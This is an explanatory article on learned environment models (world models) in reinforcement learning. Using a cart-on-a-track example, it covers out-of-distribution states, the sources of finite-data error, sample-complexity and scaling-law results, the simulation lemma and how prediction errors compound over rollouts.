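# Learned environment models outside their training regime: finite data, generalisation and the measurement of ignorance

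## What is a learned environment model, and what is its training regime?

A learned environment model is a function that predicts what happens next when an agent acts. Its parameters are learned from a record of past interaction, whereas engineers write the equations of a conventional simulator by hand. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use such models to test actions without carrying them out. Most recent work calls them world models. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. It credits a later neural version by Ha and Schmidhuber with making the idea influential in deep learning.

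Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that some work now applies the term "world model" to any internal representation that captures regularities, even if no separate function predicts the next state. Zidan and colleagues define a world model more narrowly, as one that takes the action as an input, can run forward for many steps on its own output, and produces predictions that are used to make a decision.

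### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The *state* s describes the environment at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The agent takes an *action* a, and its *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the environment then moves to state s′. Each step also brings a *reward* r, a number that scores the step. The agent tries to maximise the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

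A cart on a straight track is a small example. Its state is its position x in metres and its speed v in metres per second. The action is a push u, and time runs in steps of one second. The next position is always x′ = x + v. On dry floor the next speed is v′ = 0.5v + u, so friction halves the speed each second and the push adds to what remains. Oil covers the floor from the 8-metre mark onwards, and there v′ = 0.9v + u. Nothing is random, so each state and push leads to one next state with probability 1. The reward might be 1 for every second the cart stands at a chosen mark, and 0 otherwise.

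### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

A record of past behaviour already has the form of a supervised-learning problem, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The pair (s, a) is the input, and the next state, often together with the reward, is the answer that the model should reproduce. If there are only a few states and actions, counting is enough. The estimated transition probability is the number of times C that s′ followed the pair, divided by the number of times the pair occurs in the record:

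p̂(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / Σ C(s, a, s″), with the sum running over all next states s″.

For a pair that never occurs, this formula divides zero by zero, so a designer has to choose the model's prediction without data. Luo and colleagues give two conventions. One spreads the probability evenly over all states and assigns the lowest possible reward. The other comes from R-MAX, a 2002 algorithm. Until a pair has been visited enough times, the model assumes that it leaves the state unchanged and earns the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it and gather data.

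Counting fails when states are continuous or very numerous, and a neural network M with parameters θ takes its place. The usual training objective is the average squared one-step error,

minimise over θ: E ‖s′ − M_θ(s, a)‖².

The average E weights each state-action pair by how often it occurred under the *behaviour policy*, the policy that chose the actions during recording. A wrong prediction for a pair that this policy never produces therefore adds nothing to the loss. If the environment is random, the network can output the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over next states instead of a single prediction.

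Suppose that all the cart's data come from the first 6 m of track, with varied pushes, and that the learner fits a rule of the form v′ = αv + βu. Without noise, two transitions are enough to determine α = 0.5 and β = 1, provided that the push is not the same multiple of the speed in both. The fitted model is then exact everywhere in the data. It predicts that a cart coasting from 1 m/s will travel 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 m. On oil the true distance is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 m. The model therefore predicts that a cart crossing the 8-metre mark at 1 m/s will stop at 10 m, but it stops at 18 m.

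### Rollouts, and two uses for them

Calculating that coasting distance took more than one prediction. Each predicted speed became the model's input for the next step, and a chain of predictions like this is called a *rollout*. Oh uses "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment and "rollout" for one that a model generates. Models are usually trained on single steps from true states, but every step of a rollout after the first starts from a prediction, so errors can compound.

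An agent can use rollouts to plan. In model predictive control, which Luo and colleagues describe, the agent draws many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state and plans again. Random sampling wastes most of its candidates when there are many possible actions. The cross-entropy method, a common refinement, draws the next batch from a normal distribution shifted towards the sequences with high scores.

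The other use is to train a policy on imagined experience, so that the agent need not search at every step. Dreamer, a family of agents that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on quadrotor control, describes the version DreamerV3 as training two networks entirely on imagined rollouts, so that real data affect them only through the world model. The networks are an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future return. The critic is needed because each rollout stops after a limited number of steps.

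Both uses require predictions about behaviour that differs from the recorded behaviour. Luo and colleagues count the ability to make such predictions as an advantage of models. An estimate of a policy's reward applies only to that policy, while a model of the environment can also be used to evaluate others. Oh adds that the same model can be used for a new task by changing the reward function. But relying on a model in this way is also risky, because an improved policy may well lead to states and actions that the behaviour policy seldom or never produced.

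### The main kinds of environment model

Environment models differ most in what they predict. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) distinguishes three approaches by the space in which they predict: latent dynamics, video generation and joint embedding. Models of physical state are a fourth kind, and the simplest.

A *model of physical state*, such as the cart model, takes in quantities such as positions, speeds and joint angles, and predicts the same quantities one step later. Luo and colleagues describe the mainstream design as an ensemble of several networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian over the next state. This design works well for simulated robot locomotion, where the measured quantities contain everything that a prediction needs. The "oracle-state" predictors in *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) are a current example, trained on the simulator's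 true state variables. These models process no images, so any failure must lie in the learned dynamics.

A *latent model* compresses the observation, often a camera image, into a compact code and predicts in that code. The code has no fixed physical meaning, since training determines what each number stands for. In Dreamer's recurrent state-space model, the state has two parts, a deterministic memory h that a recurrent network carries from step to step and a random part z. *DreamTest* (2026) describes how training produces two estimates of z, a posterior that uses the current observation and a prior that learns to predict z without it. A rollout has no new observations, so the prior supplies every z. Small additional networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. DreamerV3 is still a common base for new work in late 2026. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based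 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it alongside two related models, TWISTER, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, and R2I, which uses another kind of sequence model.

A *generative video model*, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 4, outputs the coming frames of a scene. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that the company announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to the article, the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, while the user types to change the weather or add objects. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. A viewer can judge such frames by eye, but they do not give the cart's speed as a number. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers that present working models of all kinds and found only 6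 whose models let users query the state of objects or physical parameters while running.

Video models and latent models are less distinct than their names suggest. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, point out that video models typically predict in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and then decode the result into pixels. The autoencoder's code is trained for accurate reconstruction, whereas models for planning in latent space usually use a code trained to be easy to predict, which sacrifices pixel accuracy.

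A *joint-embedding model* goes further and does without reconstruction. An encoder turns the current and next observations into vectors, and a predictor learns to predict the second vector from the first and the action. The task would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same vector, so training has to prevent this collapse. LeWorldModel, which Nam and colleagues test, trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels, with a loss term meant to prevent collapse. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a larger example. Wang and colleagues report that it was trained on over a million hours of internet video and then 62 hours of unlabelled robot data. Its robot version plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating pixels. The drawback of joint-embedding models is that their predictions are vectors, which people can't check by eye.

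### The training regime and three ways of leaving it

A model's *training regime* consists of the states, actions, policies and conditions from which its data came. For the cart, these are the first 6 m of track, the speeds and pushes in the recorded runs, the habits of whoever did the pushing, and a dry floor. *Support* is the set of state-action pairs that the data-generating process can produce. *Coverage* is how densely the data set fills the pairs that matter for a task. Coverage can be poor even when support is wide. For example, the pusher may occasionally shove the cart to 3 m/s near the 6-metre mark, but the data set may contain only one such run or none.

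A state-action pair is *out of distribution* if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, or in a region of the support so rare that the data hardly constrain the model. The threshold for rarity is a matter of choice. Nam and colleagues estimate the joint density of states and actions in the training data, set the threshold at the 1st percentile of density among the training points, and report the fraction of test points above it.

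The most obvious way to leave the training regime is to reach *new states*, such as a cart position of 7 m or 9 m. The fitted model is exact at 7 m, where the floor is still dry, and wrong at 9 m. A prediction outside the data can therefore still be correct, but nothing in the recorded data distinguishes the two cases.

*New combinations of familiar states and actions* are harder to notice. Suppose that the pusher had always held the cart at constant speed, with u = 0.5v, at speeds between 0 and 1 m/s. Then v′ = v in every recorded transition, and a model that ignores the push altogether fits the record perfectly. Now let the cart coast from 1 m/s. The speed of 1 m/s occurs in the data and so does a push of zero, but never the two together, and this model predicts that the cart will roll on for ever. Nam and colleagues state the general problem. Data from a behaviour policy π reveal only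 the average transition

p^π(s′ | s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s), with the sum running over actions a.

Where the policy π hardly varies the action a in a given state, a model can reproduce this average without using a. Their example is Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a block to a target position. In the expert runs, an agent far from the block moves towards it, so a model can learn this movement as a regularity of the environment. In their variant Avoid-T, the agent has to keep away from the block, which combines positions seen in training with movements seen in training only at other positions. In their terms, such pairs lie inside the product of the separate supports of each state variable and of the action, but outside the joint support. The gap between this product and the joint support grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each allow ten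 billion combinations, and no realistic data set contains more than a small fraction of them.

The third way out is a *change in the dynamics*. The states and actions stay the same, but p(s′ | s, a) changes, as when someone spills oil at the 3-metre mark after the recording has ended. Even perfect coverage of the old floor would not help. Nam and colleagues deliberately exclude this case by holding the dynamics fixed in all their tests. Whether a surprise counts as a change in the dynamics or as a new state depends on what the state includes. The oil beyond 8 m creates new states if the model receives the position as an input, but it would be a change in the dynamics for a model that receives only speed and push.

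Two kinds of uncertainty apply to all of these cases. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and suitable data would reduce it, though how to measure it formally is a separate question. The cart's world has no aleatoric uncertainty. A Gaussian model with a single fixed variance, fitted to the dry-floor runs, would therefore estimate that variance as practically zero, and its wrong predictions at 9 m would have the same variance. The uncertainty about the floor past the 6-metre mark is all epistemic, and a few recorded pushes on the oil would remove most of it.

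## Why is a model trained on finite data imperfect even inside its training regime?

Two transitions were enough to fit the cart model exactly on the dry floor, because the formula had the right form and nothing in the cart's world was random. Neither condition holds for a robot arm or a city street, so a model of either makes errors even on transitions like those it was trained on. More data removes only one of the several causes of these errors.

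### Four parts of the error

Let L(M) be the average squared one-step error of a model M on fresh transitions from the training regime. M₀ is the best possible predictor that uses the available inputs. M_F is the best model in the class F that the learner can represent, such as all networks of a given size. M_n is the member of F with the lowest error on the n recorded transitions, and M̂ is the model that training actually produced. The error of M̂ is then

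L(M̂) = L(M₀) + [L(M_F) − L(M₀)] + [L(M_n) − L(M_F)] + [L(M̂) − L(M_n)].

In order, the terms are the errors due to noise and hidden state, approximation, estimation and optimisation.

*Noise* is the source of aleatoric uncertainty, and the error it causes cannot be removed. If gusts of wind add or subtract 0.1 m/s at random, even the true rule v′ = 0.5v + u misses by 0.1 every time. *Hidden state* looks the same in the record, but the error it causes can be removed. Suppose the pusher had recorded runs along the whole track, with half of the transitions on dry floor and half on oil, and the learner receives speed and push but not position. The same inputs then lead to 0.5v + u on dry floor and 0.9v + u on oil. The best single prediction is 0.7v + u, which is wrong by 0.2v every time. A position sensor would remove this error, and so would a memory of recent steps, since a coasting cart that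 has just lost half its speed must be on dry floor.

*Approximation error* arises when the model class does not contain the true rule, in which case the class is called misspecified. A learner that is given the position as well, but can fit only rules of the form v′ = αv + βu, will again arrive at α = 0.7 and miss by 0.2v. The remedy here is a richer class, such as one in which the friction can vary with position.

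*Estimation error* arises because a model partly fits the chance variation in a finite sample. On a windy track, the coefficients that best fit twenty transitions partly fit the gusts in those transitions, so another twenty would give slightly different coefficients. More data averages the gusts out. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error on fresh data for environments without randomness. The bound is the sum of the training error, a term that shrinks as the data set grows, and a multiple of the model class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit pure noise. A richer class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, unless the data set grows too.

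*Optimisation error* remains when training stops before it reaches M_n. Longer training or a better-chosen learning rate reduces it. This term can be negative on fresh data, because stopping early gives the network less time to fit the gusts.

More data of the same kind directly removes only the estimation error. It reduces approximation error indirectly, because a designer with more data can use a richer model class, but it does not reduce the error caused by noise or a missing sensor.

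### Estimation error in a table of frequencies

The estimation part is easiest to calculate for a model that just counts outcomes. Take one state-action pair with S possible next states, true probabilities p and observed frequencies p̂ after n independent samples. The L1 error ‖p̂ − p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors over all S outcomes. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, give a bound that they credit to Weissman and colleagues (2003). With probability at least 1 − δ,

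‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≤ √( 2 [ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ)] / n ).

The term 2^S − 2 comes from counting sets of outcomes. The L1 error is exactly twice the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes, such as "the cart ends up in one of the first three segments". There are 2^S such sets, but the empty set and the full set always have the right probability. For each of the others, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above ε/2 to e^(−nε²/2). Adding these limits over all 2^S − 2 sets and equating the total to δ gives the bound.

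With ten outcomes and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.14 after 1,000 samples, so the table may misjudge the probability of some event by up to 0.07. The bound shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 200,000 samples for a single state-action pair. A table with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 pairs. Keeping the L1 error of every pair within 0.01, with a 5 per cent chance of failure overall, takes about 380,000 samples per pair, or 3.8 billion transitions in total.

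A better proof probably could not reduce these numbers much. If all ten outcomes are equally likely, the average L1 error after 1,000 samples is about 0.076, a little over half the bound. Qian and colleagues analysed the uniform case for large n and found that the error grows in proportion to √S, where S is the number of outcomes. This contradicts a lemma published in 2017, which claimed a bound that did not depend on S.

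### How many samples planning needs

A planner can do well with a much less accurate table. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, determine how many samples near-optimal planning takes, up to a constant factor. In their setting the designer draws equally many independent transitions from every state-action pair, builds the table of frequencies and computes the best policy as if the table were true. The designer knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Let S now be the number of states in the whole environment and A the number of actions. To obtain a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum from every state, with failure probability δ, it is enough to draw a total of the order of

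S · A · ln(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples. Zurek and Chen also prove a matching lower bound for methods that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. The requirement is therefore *minimax*, meaning the smallest number that suffices for the hardest environment of a given size. The constant in their guarantee is 37², or 1,369, so the formula is more useful for how the requirement grows than as a sampling plan.

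The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The amount of data required grows with the cube of H, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000 for the same ε. If ε is instead a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, which is H, the amount grows only tenfold.

A rough calculation shows why the number of samples grows with the cube of H. The value of a next state can lie anywhere between 0 and H, so an average over n sampled next states has an error of up to about H/√n. If these errors added up over H steps, the total would be H²/√n, and n would have to be H⁴/ε² for a total error of ε. But the outcomes can't vary that much at every step, because the variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most about H². An average step therefore has a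 variance of about H and a standard deviation of √H. The errors then add up to H√H/√n, and setting this equal to ε gives n = H³/ε². *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) credits Azar and colleagues with using this "total variance" technique in 2013 to prove the cubic dependence for estimating values.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the required number of samples grows only linearly with the number of states S, although the table has S²A entries. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is ten million probabilities. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves guarantees that hold from the order of SA/(1 − γ) samples, which is one million for γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each state-action pair then has about 100 samples for 1,000 possible next states, far too few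 to estimate the distribution accurately. The guaranteed accuracy is coarse at this sample size but still meaningful, because planning needs only the average value of the next state for each pair, and errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel in that average. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) had already shown that planning in the plain estimated table achieves the best possible accuracy with any efficient planning algorithm.

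This guarantee covers only one reward function, which the designer knew beforehand. A model meant for many later tasks must get more of the separate probabilities right. The results also assume even sampling of every state-action pair, which an ordinary behaviour policy does not provide. Luo and colleagues give a requirement for the exploring algorithm R-MAX, which must reach a pair before it can sample it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, R-MAX needs on the order of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) episodes to learn a table with an L1 error below ε/2.

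### Rare and unseen outcomes

An L1 error of 0.01 is large compared with the probability of a rare accident. Suppose a wheel of the cart can jam but has not done so in 300 independent pushes. The table of frequencies then gives a jam probability of zero. If the true probability per push is q, the chance of seeing no jam in 300 pushes is (1 − q)^300. This falls to 5 per cent at q ≈ 0.01, so the 95 per cent upper bound on q is about 1 per cent. In general, the bound after n pushes without a jam is close to 3/n. At q = 0.01, a plan with 100 pushes has a 63 per cent chance of at least one jam, while the table gives a probability of zero. Ruling out a jam rate above one in a million at the same confidence level would take about three million pushes without a jam.

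Rare outcomes matter more when there are many different kinds. In *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, Berend and Kontorovich (2012) divide the average L1 error of a frequency table built from n samples into two parts. Outcomes with a probability of at least 1/n contribute error that shrinks as their counts grow. Rarer outcomes contribute up to twice their combined probability, because the sample will usually contain none or one of each. For example, if 100,000 kinds of mishap each have a probability of one in a million, together they make up 10 per cent of all transitions. After 10,000 transitions, the record contains about 1,000 mishaps, nearly all of different kinds, and the kinds missing from it still have a combined probability of 9.9 per cent.

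The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, recovers this number from the record alone. It puts the total probability of all unseen outcomes at N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once and n is the number of observations. If we remove one observation from the record, its outcome is missing from the rest only when it occurred exactly once. Removing each observation in turn therefore gives a missing outcome in N₁ of the n cases. In the example, N₁ is about 990, which gives the correct 9.9 per cent.

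The estimate gives the combined probability of the unseen outcomes but not what they are, and it assumes that future transitions come from the same distribution as the record. It also has sampling error. The 300 pushes without a jam contain no outcome that occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but a jam rate of 1 per cent is still compatible with the data.

When the number of possible outcomes has no limit, no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every distribution. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the observed frequencies still converge to the true probabilities, but that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. According to Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, the best a statistician can then hope for is a bound calculated from the sample.

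### Coverage in many dimensions

Continuous states raise a similar difficulty, because almost every state is new. One remedy is to divide each variable into intervals and collect data in every cell. The cart has three variables (position, speed and push), so ten intervals for each make 1,000 cells, and 100 transitions per cell require 100,000 transitions. A robot arm with seven joints has 21 variables (an angle, a speed and a motor torque for each joint), so ten intervals for each make 10²¹ cells. At 1,000 transitions per second, visiting each cell once would take about 32 billion years. In general, d variables with m intervals each make m^d cells. This exponential growth in d is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

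A model can do better than a table if neighbouring states behave alike. If the function to be learned is *smooth*, with s bounded derivatives, and the data are noisy, the best achievable average squared error in the worst case shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of data points and d the number of input variables. With s = 1, halving the error takes about 6 times the data for the cart's three variables and about 2,900 times for the arm's 21. If the arm's dynamics had ten bounded derivatives, it would take about 4 times the data. But physical systems are often not smooth where it matters. The cart's friction jumps at the edge of the oil, and a robot hand's motion changes abruptly when it touches an object. A smooth model blurs such a jump unless the data are dense on both sides of it.

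*Low-dimensional structure* can help even more. If the arm's recorded movements vary in only three independent ways, the learner faces roughly a three-dimensional problem, even though each data point has 21 coordinates. The benefit lasts only while the arm keeps to those movements. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests that structure in natural data also explains why large networks improve so regularly with more data: images and text contain regularities whose strength follows a power law, and networks learn to exploit them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it does not predict a single rate of improvement for all data.

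### Measured scaling laws

Worst-case formulas give little idea of how accurate a real video or robot model will be, so researchers train models of many sizes and fit a curve to the measured loss. A common form is

L(N, D) = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the term with N represents approximation error, the term with D represents estimation error, and L∞ is a floor that neither removes. It treats such a law as a local empirical fit, since the exponents can change from one range to another. For world models, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, found the same types of power law as for language models, with coefficients that depend heavily on the task, the architecture and the tokenizer, which converts the input into units for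 the network. *WoW* (2025), a paper on a robot video model, reports a power-law improvement in a measure of video quality as the training set grew from 30,000 to 2 million samples.

Two papers from 2026 give exponents over a wide range. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained more than 200 video models on driving footage and tested them on separate trips from the same collection, which is as close to the training regime as such tests come. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained joint-embedding models on 23 robot data sets and measured the error over nine-step rollouts. The RoboJEPA test scenes did not appear in training, so its figures include some generalisation to new surroundings. The exponents below describe how fast the loss approaches its fitted floor. With an exponent of 0.15, ten times the compute removes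 about 30 per cent of the remaining gap between the loss and that floor.

| Model and test | What grows | Exponent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving video | Parameters | 0.21 | 1.6 million to 1.1 billion |
| Driving video | Samples seen, with repeats | 0.74 on average (0.66 to 0.84) | up to 28 million |
| Driving video | Training compute | 0.15 | best of about 200 of these models |
| Robot, real scenes | Training compute | 0.15 | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² operations |
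| Robot, simulated scenes | Training compute | 0.10 | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² operations |

The driving law extrapolated well. It predicted a loss of 0.0753 for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the trained model reached 0.0781. Besnier and colleagues attribute the gap to optimisation, because they had to lower the learning rate during training to keep the large model stable. For the robot models, a curve whose exponent changes with compute predicted the performance of the largest models two to three times more accurately than the fixed exponents in the table. On real scenes, the exponent rises from about 0.14 at the low end of the compute range to 0.53 at the high end.

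The exponent of 0.74 describes improvement with exposure, not with new data. Exposure is the number of clips that the model processes during training, including repeats. When Besnier and colleagues held exposure fixed at 12.5 million clips and cut the unique footage from 5,500 hours to 55, the loss of a model with 135 million parameters rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. It rose sharply only when they cut the footage to 5.5 hours, so that the model saw each clip about 2,000 times. For a model of that size, then, most of the steep improvement came from longer training, which reduces optimisation error.

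The fitted floor also doesn't measure the noise in the environment. In the driving models it falls from 0.147 for the smallest to 0.078 for the one with 1.1 billion parameters, so much of the small model's floor is approximation error. For the simulated robot scenes, the floor is 0.075 with a fixed exponent and 0.171 with a changing one. Zholus and colleagues also lowered the floor by using longer rollouts and sharper images at the end of training. Their conclusion that the models are close to saturation therefore applies to one training recipe and one collection of data.

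An average loss can also fall while predictions of rare transitions stay poor. The full driving set contains about 6.3 million training clips, and the 55-hour version about 63,000. A manoeuvre that occurs once in 100,000 clips would appear about 63 times in the full set and probably not at all in the reduced one. Even if the model's loss on that manoeuvre were ten times the average, the overall loss would rise by less than 0.01 per cent. The small difference between 0.0939 and 0.0980 is therefore no evidence that 55 hours are enough for unusual events. Besnier and colleagues found that their data were biased towards driving straight ahead. When they later trained the models to follow a given path, they sampled rare manoeuvres more often than they occur in the footage, and they tested on equal numbers of clips from eleven types of manoeuvre.

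The robot models had a similar problem with object contact. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error tracked success closely on simple tasks, such as moving the hand to a target, which the models learned at around 10²⁰ training operations. But none of the models could push an object towards a target until about 10²² operations, even though the average error had been falling smoothly. One likely reason is that the error is averaged over all patches of the image, and a small object occupies few of them. Zholus and colleagues recommend that designers build tests for the abilities they need before estimating how much training those abilities require.

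## How does a small prediction error become a bad decision?

Average one-step error is a poor guide to how much reward an agent loses by trusting a model. Prediction errors distort the estimated value of each plan, and the agent then picks a plan by comparing those estimates. An error that looks negligible in a single prediction can grow both when the plans are valued and when the agent chooses between them.

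### From transition error to value error

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a model's estimate of a fixed policy's value. Let V(s) be the average discounted reward that the policy collects from state s in the true environment, and V̂(s) the same quantity in the model. The rewards lie between 0 and R, and the model predicts them correctly. In every state, the L1 distance between the model's next-state probabilities P̂ and the true probabilities P is at most e. The proof below follows the one in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

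The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference between V and V̂. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) then gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the damage from one wrong transition. V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). The differences P − P̂ add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from V does not change the sum. Subtracting the midpoint of the range leaves values no larger than R/(2(1 − γ)) in size, and the first term is therefore at most γeR/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is an average of the value errors at the next states. If D is the largest value error in any state, this term is at most γD. Together,

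D ≤ γeR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and so D ≤ γeR/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 49.5, and the largest possible value is 100. A model whose probabilities are off by no more than half a percentage point for any event may therefore give an estimate of a policy's value that is off by about half the maximum. An error of 0.01 in the predicted reward would add only 1 to the bound. A wrong transition has a much larger effect because it can put the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

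Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates. Its proof charges the model for misdirecting a fresh e/2 of the total probability at every step, which would come to 100 per cent after 200 steps. But a run that has already gone astray can't go astray again. At least a fraction (1 − e/2)^t of the probability is still in the right place after t steps, or 37 per cent after 200. Adding up the rewards on this basis gives

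D ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)),

which is 33.1 for the same numbers. The gap between the two bounds widens as the model gets worse. At e = 0.05 the old bound is 247.5, which is useless on a scale of 100, and the new one is 71.2.

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound can hold for every environment. The cart's jamming wheel is a similar case. Suppose the cart earns 1 for every second it can still move, and the wheel jams permanently with probability 0.005 per push, but the model gives jamming a probability of zero. The L1 error is 0.01. The value under the model is 100, but the true value is 66.9. A record of 300 pushes would contain no jam about 22 per cent of the time, so an accurate table of observed frequencies could easily have this error.

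Most errors do less harm than the bound allows, because the bound assumes that the errors all make predicted states too good or all make them too bad. Sampling errors in a table are random and largely cancel, so planning needs far fewer samples than the lemma suggests. Errors from a missing sensor or an overly simple model class can be systematic, so they need not cancel.

The lemma compares a single policy's score in the model with its score in the real world. A planner uses the model to choose among many policies, then acts in the real world. The policy it chooses scores at least as well in the model as the policy that is actually best, so it can do worse in the real world only if the model overestimates the chosen policy, underestimates the best one, or both. If the error bound holds for every policy, the loss is at most twice the bound, or 66.2 points here.

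### Growth and decay along a rollout

The lemma counts probabilities and ignores distances. If a model predicts a speed of 0.501 m/s and the true speed is 0.500, what matters is whether the small gap widens. The *Lipschitz constant* K of the dynamics limits how fast nearby states can separate. Two states at a distance d from each other lead, under the same action, to next states at most Kd apart. If each prediction also adds a new error of at most ε, the total error E after t + 1 steps satisfies

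E(t + 1) ≤ K·E(t) + ε, and so E(t) ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(t−1)).

If K is below 1, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − K). If K = 1, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if K is above 1, it can grow exponentially. The table gives the limit for ε = 0.01.

| K | Error after 10 steps, at most | Error after 50 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
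| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |

The cart on dry floor shows two of these patterns at once. Friction halves any speed error at each step, so if the model adds an error of 0.01 m/s per step, the total speed error levels off at 0.02 m/s. Nothing corrects the position error, so it grows by about 2 cm per second, and after 50 seconds the predicted cart is almost a metre from the real one.

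Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend this calculation to an agent that reacts to what it sees. In a rollout the policy responds to the predicted state, so a wrong state also leads to a wrong action. If the policy's own Lipschitz constant is K_π, the error can grow by a factor of K(1 + K_π) per step. For environments without randomness, the error in the predicted return is then at most

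ε_r/(1 − γ) + ε · γK_r(1 + K_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK(1 + K_π))],

where ε_r is the largest error in the predicted reward and K_r the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The formula applies only if γK(1 + K_π) is below 1, so that discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the errors grow. At γ = 0.99 this allows the errors to grow by about 1 per cent per step at most.

Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 small test problems with known constants. It held in every one and was almost exact in a few, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error. One reason is that it treats every reaction of the policy as harmful. For example, the policy u = −0.6v turns the unstable system v′ = 1.1v + u into v′ = 0.5v, so errors halve at every step. Yet the formula gives a growth factor of 1.1 × 1.6 = 1.76 and no guarantee for γ = 0.99. Feedback that steadies a robot also steadies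 predictions about it, and a bound built from separate constants doesn't account for this.

The same paper suggests that the dynamics will usually be the weaker part of a model. In a synthetic control task, ten times the data cut the error in the learned reward by about 89 per cent, but the error in the learned dynamics by only 22 per cent. Timor and colleagues point out that a reward is one number, while a next state has many. The exact rates apply to one architecture and one artificial environment.

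Measurements on robots and simple simulated systems support the distinction between fading and growing errors. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on 100 recorded runs of a linear system with three state variables and an adjustable eigenvalue, the factor by which a deviation eventually shrinks or grows at each step. When the system was clearly stable, the error levelled off after a short horizon. As the eigenvalue approached 1, the predictions became much worse, and beyond 1 they diverged too fast to plot. More noise raised the error without making it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on error growth as long as the dynamics stayed comparable. No type of network was best on every system, and the choice of network mattered less than the system.

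These results are weaker evidence for long rollouts than they may seem. Lambert and colleagues drew the effect of the actions at random for each run, so no model could learn it, and removing that effect cut the error about a hundredfold. On this system, always predicting zero did about as well as the networks. An error can therefore level off because the prediction is no better than guessing a typical state. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their cases the error levelled off when the predictions were already useless for control.

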